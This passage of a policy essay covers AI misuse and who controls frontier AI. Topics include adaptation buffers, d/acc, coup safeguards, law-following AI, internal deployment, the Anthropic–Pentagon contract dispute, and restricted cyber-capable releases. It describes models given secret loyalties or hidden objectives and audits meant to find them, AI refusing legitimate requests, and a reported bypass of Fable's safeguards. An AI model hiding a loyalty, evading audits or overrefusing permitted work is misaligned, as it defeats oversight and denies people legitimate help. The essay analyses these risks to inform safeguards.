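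Most people who want to run an open-weight model at scale have to rent computers in a data centre, so a cloud company that knew its customers could notice some kinds of misuse and stop them. Kryś and colleagues consider such customer checks useful against people who split a large training run between providers to avoid oversight, but say work on the checks is moving too slowly. The checks would not prevent misuse of a model small enough to run at home.

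For cyberattacks, the most useful outside measure is patching software faster, because attackers may need only a few days to exploit a newly published flaw, as they did in the PaperCut campaign. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly.

Software defence has the longest record of any measure outside the model. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their programs automatically, strengthened browsers and operating systems, and sent out fixes faster. The response did not include restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and have been free for anyone to download. Attackers could use them too, but defenders knew their own systems better and benefited more.

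This history is good evidence that defenders can adapt, but weaker evidence that they will adapt in time. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the balance was briefly "completely upset" and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They expect another rough transition, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies most at risk. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software doesn't help much if the hospital has nobody to install the update.

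Public health measures are the last defence, for when everything else has failed. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if they infect fewer. Suppose each person would infect three others without precautions. If filtered indoor air prevents half of those infections, and masks and staying at home prevent 40 per cent of the rest, the number falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, and the outbreak dies out, though no single measure would have been enough.

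Clean air and masks can protect people before anyone identifies the pathogen, whereas a vaccine has to match it. Vaccines, masks and ventilation have all worked against natural diseases, but an attacker might choose or design a pathogen that resists some of them.

### The adaptation buffer

Most of these measures are slow, but the delay before dangerous abilities spread gives society some time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

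Her argument starts from the falling cost, described earlier, of reaching any fixed level of ability. Governments can keep watching the few organisations able to train the best models, but misuse becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, which more and more people can afford.

Toner compares preventing the spread of AI to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Preventing the spread of AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

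She therefore wants to use the buffer to prepare. Defenders can also lengthen it, either by forecasting dangerous abilities before they appear or by delaying their spread. Let *G* be the gap in months between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first open-weight model with it, and let *W* be the months of warning before the first model appears. A defence that takes *M* months is ready in time if

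*M ≤ W + G*.

In 2026 the average gap was about four months. The table compares a buffer of four months and no earlier warning with one of ten months, which could come from a forecast six months ahead or from delaying open-weight releases by six months. The time each measure takes is invented:

| Measure | Months needed | Months unprotected with a 4-month buffer | Months unprotected with a 10-month buffer |
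|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a widely used program and get the fix to most users | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Build up a national stockpile of masks | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Replace outdated computer systems in hospitals | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Pass and enforce a law on screening DNA orders | 24 | 20 | 14 |

Four months may be enough time to fix software but not to change an institution. Slow measures have to begin before anyone knows exactly which ability is coming, so it makes sense to start with ones that help against many threats, such as providing clean air and keeping hospital computers up to date.

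The real buffer could be shorter or longer than the average gap. For cyberattacks, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026. Noticing the ability and persuading people to act takes up some of that time. But defenders get extra time if a company warns them while its model is still in testing. Toner wrote in 2025 of a lag of "months or years", and four months is at the short end of that range.

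Forecasts can also be wrong. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. But in the trial described earlier, novices with AI models from that year were no more likely than novices without them to complete the full sequence of laboratory tasks. Preparing too early costs money, but a stockpile of masks is also useful in a natural epidemic.

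Toner thinks society should put its effort into using whatever time the buffer provides, but she doesn't claim that it will be long enough. She writes that she wouldn't like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would go further and steer technology towards defence. He calls this d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues for speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, provided they don't give more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, tests for airborne viruses, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions.

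He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Portable air testers get a software update within days of the virus's discovery. Filtered air slows the spread, and the outbreak ends after 60 per cent of people voluntarily follow simple advice about masks and staying at home, without any single authority having to get everything right.

The two parts of the programme support each other. Buterin thinks free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects either fighting that ends with rule by the strongest or a protector who takes permanent control. Spreading AI widely without building defences would therefore not keep power spread out for long. But a central authority that builds the defences can also be a danger. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid travels through the air.

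Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that there may not be time. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, building good things faster won't be enough, and someone also has to slow down the bad ones. He would prefer to do this through legal liability, mainly for users but also for the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or power company would then have a financial reason to secure its computers before an attack.

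If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. This would give defenders much more time than a four-month gap, but it would create the sort of central control he otherwise distrusts. He tries to limit the danger by making the approval apply to all the chips or none, so nobody could switch off only a rival's machines. He also concedes that governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

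Much of what this programme calls for has not been built yet. Some parts, such as indoor air filters, already exist, but the system for pausing chips is only a proposal.

### Must defence hold against every weapon?

A critic who welcomes all these defences can still object that they have to work against every cheap weapon AI makes possible. Countries could try to control the ingredients instead, as they do with uranium, but AI might find ways to make terrible weapons from ordinary materials. Preventing mirror life might mean monitoring every laboratory and supply order, and searching for hidden laboratories. A government able to do that could restrict advanced AI instead, perhaps with less intrusion into people's lives.

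On this view, the best models should stay closed at least until defences are in place everywhere. Defences would still be worth building, because each weapon they defeat is one less reason to restrict AI. If society could defend against mirror life but not against tiny armed drones, it could safely share models that can design mirror life but can't design such drones.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that modest restrictions on AI would expand. Limits on the leading companies, they argue, would gain only a few months, because other developers would catch up. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, decide which research people may publish, and perhaps even restrict paid access to capable hosted models. The next powerful technology would bring demands for the same measures. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour restrictions to say at what point they would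 stop adding them.

They judge a policy by whether it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who did nothing wrong, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these that apply, the stronger the justification has to be. As a warning, they cite the American government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software and its investigation of a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. However, the example favours their side because encryption mainly protects people, while a recipe for a new pathogen protects almost nobody.

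Their other reply is that restriction is brittle. If the defence depends entirely on keeping AI expensive or secret, a single discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat it and leave no other protection. In their earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a normal technology, they call resilience "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Resilience spreads the defence over many institutions, so the failure of one matters less.

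This is a better reply to the charge of intrusiveness than to the worry that some weapons may have no defence. Screening DNA orders affects a limited number of suppliers and their customers, and is much less intrusive than deciding who may publish an AI model. But if anyone could make a weapon from kitchen supplies, restricting AI models would be less intrusive than restricting the ingredients, at least while training a dangerous model still required a large data centre. Neither Toner nor Kapoor and Narayanan show that a defence exists for every weapon AI might design, and nobody could show that in advance. Their case is strongest for software and for diseases similar to those doctors already know.

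Kryś and colleagues write that governments may not need to intervene in decentralised AI if it stays well behind the best models and defenders can develop good enough technology. Open-weight models are close behind the best models, so much depends on how good the defences are.

Those defences are still mostly unbuilt, at least in the United States. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience so far "underwhelming". They blame the difficulty of getting a legislature to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to change what they do. By contrast, restricting a few AI companies may need only an order from the president, and it puts the burden on the firms that created the risk.

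## What can restrain those who control the most capable AI?

A president who orders restrictions on AI companies can exempt their own agencies. Similarly, the head of an AI company can switch off the refusals, filters and bans that stop customers from misusing its models. Other people can restrain either of them only if they can refuse to take part, or at least notice what is happening and object in time.

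### Six ways to share control

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends a range of measures for this. The table lists six of them. The enforcers are mostly the report's suggestions, while the last column is partly inference:

| Measure | Who could enforce it | How a determined leader might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on legitimate use, in model specifications and contracts | Developers; suppliers to the government; courts, if the rules become law | Rewrite the specification, switch to a laxer supplier or change the law |
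| Audits for secret loyalties | Outside auditors, backed by regulators or large customers | Deny them access, or hide the loyalty with better AI than theirs |
| Security that binds senior executives | Security staff, and colleagues whose approval the executive needs | Replace them with loyal people or AI, or claim an emergency |
| Disclosure of capabilities and computing use | Legislators, regulators, auditors and employees | Classify the information, or report it selectively |
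| Access for several independent institutions | Governments, through laws and contracts; company boards | Hold back the best model or most of the computing power |
| Military AI from several suppliers | The defence ministry, and the legislature that funds it | Merge the suppliers, or let them all depend on one developer |

The rules would go into model specifications, which describe how a developer wants its model to behave and are used to train it. Forethought wants specifications to require models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI. Secret loyalties need a separate rule because inserting one may not be illegal. A company can rewrite its specification at any time, while a law is hard to pass but also hard to repeal. Contracts are between the two in how hard they are to change, since a government that buys AI can't change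 the terms alone.

Rules about what a model should refuse can be too lenient to catch a plot made up of harmless-looking tasks, or so strict that the model keeps refusing legitimate work and a leader has a respectable excuse for removing them. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs, look for patterns across many conversations, and compare what people asked for with their official duties. This monitoring could expose a plot that takes months, but it comes too late to stop an armed robot from obeying a single bad order.

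Audits for secret loyalties depend heavily on what the auditors can see. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. An executive hiding a secret loyalty would want to keep auditors away from the data and could plausibly use commercial secrecy as an excuse. Forethought suggests that internal teams do the deeper audit when a company won't give outsiders full access, but those teams work for the executive.

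Forethought regards senior executives as the most dangerous insiders, so it wants security rules that they can't override. Separate teams would write the specification, turn it into training data and train the model, and several people would review all the code. After training, the developer would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several safe places. Regular checks against it would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty the model already had when the developer took the fingerprint.

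A company could require several people's permission to use versions of a model without safeguards, or it could avoid making them. But researchers constantly retrain models, and any retraining might remove the safeguards. Forethought says this problem needs more research. It also wants separate human teams to stay in charge of each stage of the work, even after AI can do it. Otherwise an executive could have one AI system write the code for a secret loyalty and another approve it.

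Outsiders can't object to a capability they don't know about. Forethought asks developers to disclose what their models can do, including models that only their own staff use, and to disclose who is using computing power, how much, and for what purpose. If publishing this information would help terrorists or foreign spies, developers would still share it with many employees, officials, auditors and legislators from all major parties. The AI systems would also alert independent people when someone asked for help with a coup.

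How widely to share access to an AI ability depends on what the ability is. Forethought would make AI help with political strategy public wherever possible, give hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems, and give AI research abilities to employees and auditors. It would keep weapons design abilities out of general circulation but have several public bodies oversee them. Even when people have equal access to a model, someone with far more computing power can run many more copies of it.

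Buying military AI from several suppliers protects an army only if the suppliers don't all rely on the same developer. If two drone makers design their weapons with the same company's model, and that model has a secret loyalty, both might pass it on to their drones. Forethought also proposes dividing command. Different officers could each control a small group of weapons, or large groups could act only when several people approved an order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. An emergency off-switch would work without relying on the AI's judgement.

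Many of these measures may be worth adopting even if a leader can remove them. Forethought's best argument for this is that many people who might seize power are opportunists. A president may never have considered a coup until an unrestricted model recommends one as the surest way to get what he wants. A measure that denies him that model may prevent the attempt, even if he could have removed the measure with enough effort. Removing it would also antagonise the people who benefit from it, and they might resist.

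This works only where other people are strong enough to resist. Forethought limits its analysis of remedies to democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more broadly. A dictator who already controls the courts, the legislature and the AI companies has little reason to adopt these remedies. They would therefore do little if an autocracy overtook the democracies in AI, which nonplus ranked among the two most likely cases.

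### Refusing illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide when they refuse such orders. Law is a natural standard because no company or president is supposed to write it alone, and a coup nearly always breaks it. A general who told his robots to surround the parliament would be giving a plainly illegal order, and so would an executive who asked his AI workers to hack the defence ministry.

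Training AI systems to follow the law is a much weaker restraint on a leader who controls the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The authorities had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the hall during the vote. An AI system trained to follow German law would have had to decide whether that vote was valid and, if so, would have helped to enforce the decrees that followed.

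Somebody also has to decide what an unclear law means. Forethought considers training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the law, but that person could have intentions that the text doesn't reveal. It is more natural to let a court or committee decide, but if every AI system deferred completely to that body, its members could take power themselves. Courts can't do this today because an army would probably ignore judges who claimed the right to govern. Forethought prefers an AI that predicts what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith. The AI then has to judge whether they are, and whoever trains it can influence that judgement.

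Even so, having to change the law first would slow a usurper down, because he would need votes, appointments or an emergency decree, and most of those happen in public. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, a fixed rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, so that a government would need human troops to put down an uprising. That rule would hold even if the law changed, unless someone retrained the weapons.

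### Models that never leave the company

Many safety checks take place before a company releases a model, so they may miss a model that the company keeps for itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first and, increasingly, to stay there. An AI that can do AI research is worth most to a company whose competitors don't have it.

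No customer, journalist or independent researcher can test an internal model. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use such a model to gather economic and political power without outsiders noticing, until it could disrupt democratic institutions. Their report appeared in 2025, and by late 2026 Anthropic had a stronger internal model that it didn't intend to release. Keeping a dangerous model private can be the cautious choice, but outsiders then have even more reason to ask what the company is doing with it.

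Existing law may cover more of companies' internal use of AI than it seems to. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could include internal use. A company would probably dispute that reading if it mattered. Other industries already accept rules that apply before a product is sold. For example, laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens have to limit who can handle them.

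Stix and colleagues recommend that companies decide who may use their strongest internal models and for what, and set up a board and a technical team to supervise that use. They also want companies to test whether an internal model is secretly pursuing its own goals, tell selected staff and government agencies what it can do, and plan for emergencies with the government. These recommendations are addressed to the companies themselves, which is a weakness if the chief executive is the one who might misuse the models. An oversight board would restrain a chief executive much better if its members couldn't be chosen or dismissed by that person.

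### If the government runs the project

The government would be both developer and customer if it merged the leading companies into one AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should. She proposes seven features to make such a project safer:

1. Channels for reporting dangers and dissent
2. Procedures for pausing development
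3. A board with binding authority
4. Internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk
5. A body that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises
6. Research on how to verify international agreements
7. Limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research

The main addition to Forethought's list is the power to stop work quickly. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The staff would have to convince the board that it was safe to resume. Employees who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case before a panel. The body that tracks rivals would be separate from the developers, who might otherwise exaggerate the competition to justify going faster.

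Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that would get its authority from Congress. One model for it is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members to that board, no more than three from any one party, and the Senate confirms them. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, hers could forbid the project from training a larger model or using a new one for research. Decisions that might be irreversible would need more than a simple majority.

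These features would restrain the project's staff and managers far more than they would restrain the president. Hastings-Woodhouse is mostly worried about AI that escapes control and about extreme misuse such as biological weapons. She wants the board to judge whether a model is technically safe and to leave its strategic use to policymakers. A model that obeyed the president perfectly might pass all the board's tests, and he could then use it against his opponents.

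The crisis plans in Hastings-Woodhouse's report cover a coup by people inside the project, and suggest an emergency shutdown or military intervention in response. A shutdown would help if someone outside the plot could still carry it out. Military intervention would require an army that doesn't depend on the project's AI and a president who isn't part of the coup. The report otherwise leaves out the risk of concentrated power, though Hastings-Woodhouse says it deserves serious attention.

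### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) tested whether a supplier can restrain a government by contract. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic was one of four American companies that signed contracts with the department in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

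Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He did so formally on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label may also force military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

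Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said current AI models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It objected to mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent any such surveillance that the law allows.

The Department of War argued that it can't depend on software that might refuse to work during an operation, because it feared that people might die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

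Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, gave a broader reason on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic bars the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, work that many of the department's suppliers do. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two prohibitions in the court's account.

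The department also has a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, so a company that decides which lawful operations an army may carry out has a power nobody elected it to hold. The reply is that refusing to sell a product for two purposes gives a company far less power than commanding an army would, and the department could still buy from someone else.

Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Given Hegseth's order in January, these companies probably accepted "any lawful use" or something close to it, though their contracts may contain other limits. The department also kept using Claude for a time. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This casts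 doubt on the claim that Claude was an urgent danger, although the department may have had no replacement ready.

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. It won the first case in August, when Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them in public.

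On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this law, on the security of federal purchasing, doesn't require a bad motive, and that it was enough for the department's concern to be reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also thought it significant that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send it updates. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals.

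On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Seventeen former national security officials support the company. In a brief quoted by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they say that no developer can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They served under both parties, though the best-known signatories worked for Democratic presidents. A think tank aligned with Trump has sided with the department.

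*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government asked the court to deny Anthropic a rehearing, saying that the case raises no broadly important legal question. Two days later the court had not announced a decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the exclusion remains in force. Anthropic says that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. Its refusal has also helped it commercially, with Harris and Cho noting a surge in public use of Claude.

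Forethought was right in 2025 that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. Hegseth never got Anthropic to drop its limits, but he could stop buying from the company and penalise it, and other companies were willing to take its place. Even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would only establish that the government may not punish a company for insisting on the two limits, and would not make the department accept them.

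Having several suppliers made the limits easier to avoid, because a contract limit restrains a government only if every adequate supplier insists on it. If each of nine suppliers has an independent 70 per cent chance of holding firm, the chance that all nine do is about 4 per cent. Having several suppliers does help against secret loyalties, because a plotter who has corrupted one of the nine controls only part of the army's AI. Congress could fix the weakness of contract limits by passing a law that binds the department whichever company it buys from.

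The court's concern about updates is also close to Forethought's worry that the head of an AI company could influence an army through its software. Excluding Anthropic does little to reduce that danger, because Anthropic stated its limits openly, while a company with a secret loyalty would accept whatever terms the department proposed.

### Audits, an accord and embedded evaluators

By late 2026 there were three newer checks on AI companies, but only one, Illinois's SB 315, was a law. It requires audits, so a company can't simply drop them when they become inconvenient. How far an audit restrains a chief executive depends on what the auditor examines. An audit that only compares a company's conduct with its published safety plan will miss a secret loyalty if the plan doesn't mention secret loyalties. A state generally can't regulate how the federal government uses AI, so SB 315 offers little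 protection against misuse by a president.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A board committee could restrain a chief executive if its members were independent and saw the right information. Trump said he would name the person to oversee the accord, which makes the accord a poor check on him or on an alliance between a president and a company.

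Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company. Amodei called for them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. They come closest to what Stix and colleagues want, because they could examine models that the public never sees. Unless a law guarantees their access, the company can limit what they see or send them away, though sending them away would be a warning to everyone else.

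None of these checks deals directly with misuse by the leaders. Testing how well a model can hack or design a virus doesn't show what the chief executive asks it to do. To find that out, evaluators would need logs of how executives and officials use the most capable models, access to the training data, and the right to report their findings to legislators from more than one party.

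## Where do the two sets of remedies conflict, and can one arrangement serve both?

An evaluator who can see everything an AI company does with its best model could also leak the model or misuse it. So could every auditor, official or rival who is there to keep an eye on the company's leaders. Keeping a dangerous capability from many people leaves it with a few, while sharing it to restrain those few gives more people the means to do harm. Many remedies for misuse therefore have a cost:

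| Measure | Misuse it should reduce | Misuse it could make easier |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best models and their weights private | Attacks by strangers and customers | Abuse by the people who still have them |
| Monitoring what people ask AI to do | Fraud, hacking and work on weapons | Spying on dissidents, journalists and business rivals |
| Tracking advanced chips | Secret training by terrorists or hostile states | Cutting off anyone the government dislikes |
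| Giving several institutions access to the best models | Coups by a leader with AI that nobody else can match | Leaks and thefts, because more people can use the models |
| Publishing what the best models can do | Secret preparations by a company or government | Well-aimed thefts, because outsiders learn what is worth stealing |

The conflict is worst for abilities that attackers and defenders both need. Hospitals, banks and armies want to know about flaws in their software, and so do their attackers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each kept the full abilities of a model from the general public because it was so good at finding such flaws.

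### Two restricted releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

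Anthropic worked with the American government and others before the June expansion, but it chose the recipients itself. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a sensible criterion, that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. Fixing such code also protects people who will never use the model. But the first group also included some of the world's most powerful technology companies, including Amazon and Google, which are investors in Anthropic.

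Defenders gained a great deal from early access. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as rated.

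Repairing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some asked it to slow down. From its scans so far, Anthropic expected to find nearly 3,900 such flaws. If maintainers made all 75 fixes in the six weeks since the launch, fixing 3,900 would take about six years at that rate. The pace should be faster than this, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic had probably missed some fixes, but even at ten times the rate the work would take about seven months.

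Defenders may not have much longer than that. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In April, the same month as Mythos Preview, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already seen one of its largest jumps in hacking ability from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A 7-month delay from April would end in November 2026, though AISI warns that past delays don't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

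Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than those in earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run. Better closed models can keep defenders ahead only if somebody uses them to repair a hospital's or water company's software before its attackers get weaker models.

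OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more selectively in September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model with safeguards, but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of "alpha testers", with a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue to get them later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose testers who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, and declined to name the organisations. Governments break into computers as well as defend them, so it matters which agencies have access.

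Safeguards on the public version also hinder defenders. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. But OpenAI expected the safeguards to disrupt some legitimate security work. Forlini reports that when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, Anthropic's models refused Hugging Face's requests for help, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

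OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by giving more defenders access to their models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue removes some safeguards, while a higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers a specialised hacking model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other help. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's best models.

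Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. A leak becomes more likely as more of them get access. Suppose each organisation has an independent 0.5 per cent chance per year that an insider or thief will misuse its access. The chance of at least one case in a year is 22 per cent with 50 organisations, 63 per cent with 200 and over 99 per cent with 1,000. Such misuse is far less serious than the theft of model weights because the company can cut off a stolen account, though the thief will still know about any flaws already found.

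### Who should decide?

The government can also overrule a company's choice of users. On 12 June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models had all the capabilities this method revealed.

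Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. By October it was offering a newer Mythos model to approved users. The order shows a weakness of sharing access to protect against coups. A legislature or court that relied on a company's servers for its AI could lose it within hours, perhaps just when it needed advice on resisting the president. Keeping the weights on its own computers would avoid this, but would create another copy that could be stolen.

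Some critics think private companies shouldn't be making these choices at all. In the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may work with the best models and which research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski mainly objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

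He also thinks secrecy is bad for safety, because medicine and aviation became safer when many people could find and correct mistakes. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments and charities, where scientists could use large computers and the best models without joining a leading AI company. It wouldn't match the companies' budgets, but he hopes it would explore methods they overlook.

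Konwinski doesn't discuss Mythos Preview or say what the commons would do if it built a similar model. Publishing the weights would take away the defenders' head start. Keeping them private would make the commons another gatekeeper, though probably one that answered to more people. The commons could still reduce the companies' power, since a researcher whom Anthropic had turned away could apply there.

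### Watching everyone

Restricted release stops working when people can download the dangerous ability. The authorities then have to watch many more people and places. Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world is an extreme form of this surveillance. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers four responses to technologies that could devastate civilisation: restricting their development, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks the world might delay some dangerous inventions but could hardly stop all research, and he expects little from changing motives.

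That leaves policing good enough to stop almost any individual from carrying out an attack, and global governance strong enough to stop states from attacking one another. The two depend on each other, because a pathogen released in one badly policed country could spread to all the others. If a dangerous invention might spread within weeks, the surveillance needed for this policing would have to be in place before anyone knew what the invention was.

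Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they come in and alerts a human officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. The system blurs intimate images and can hide people's identities until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people watch the officers.

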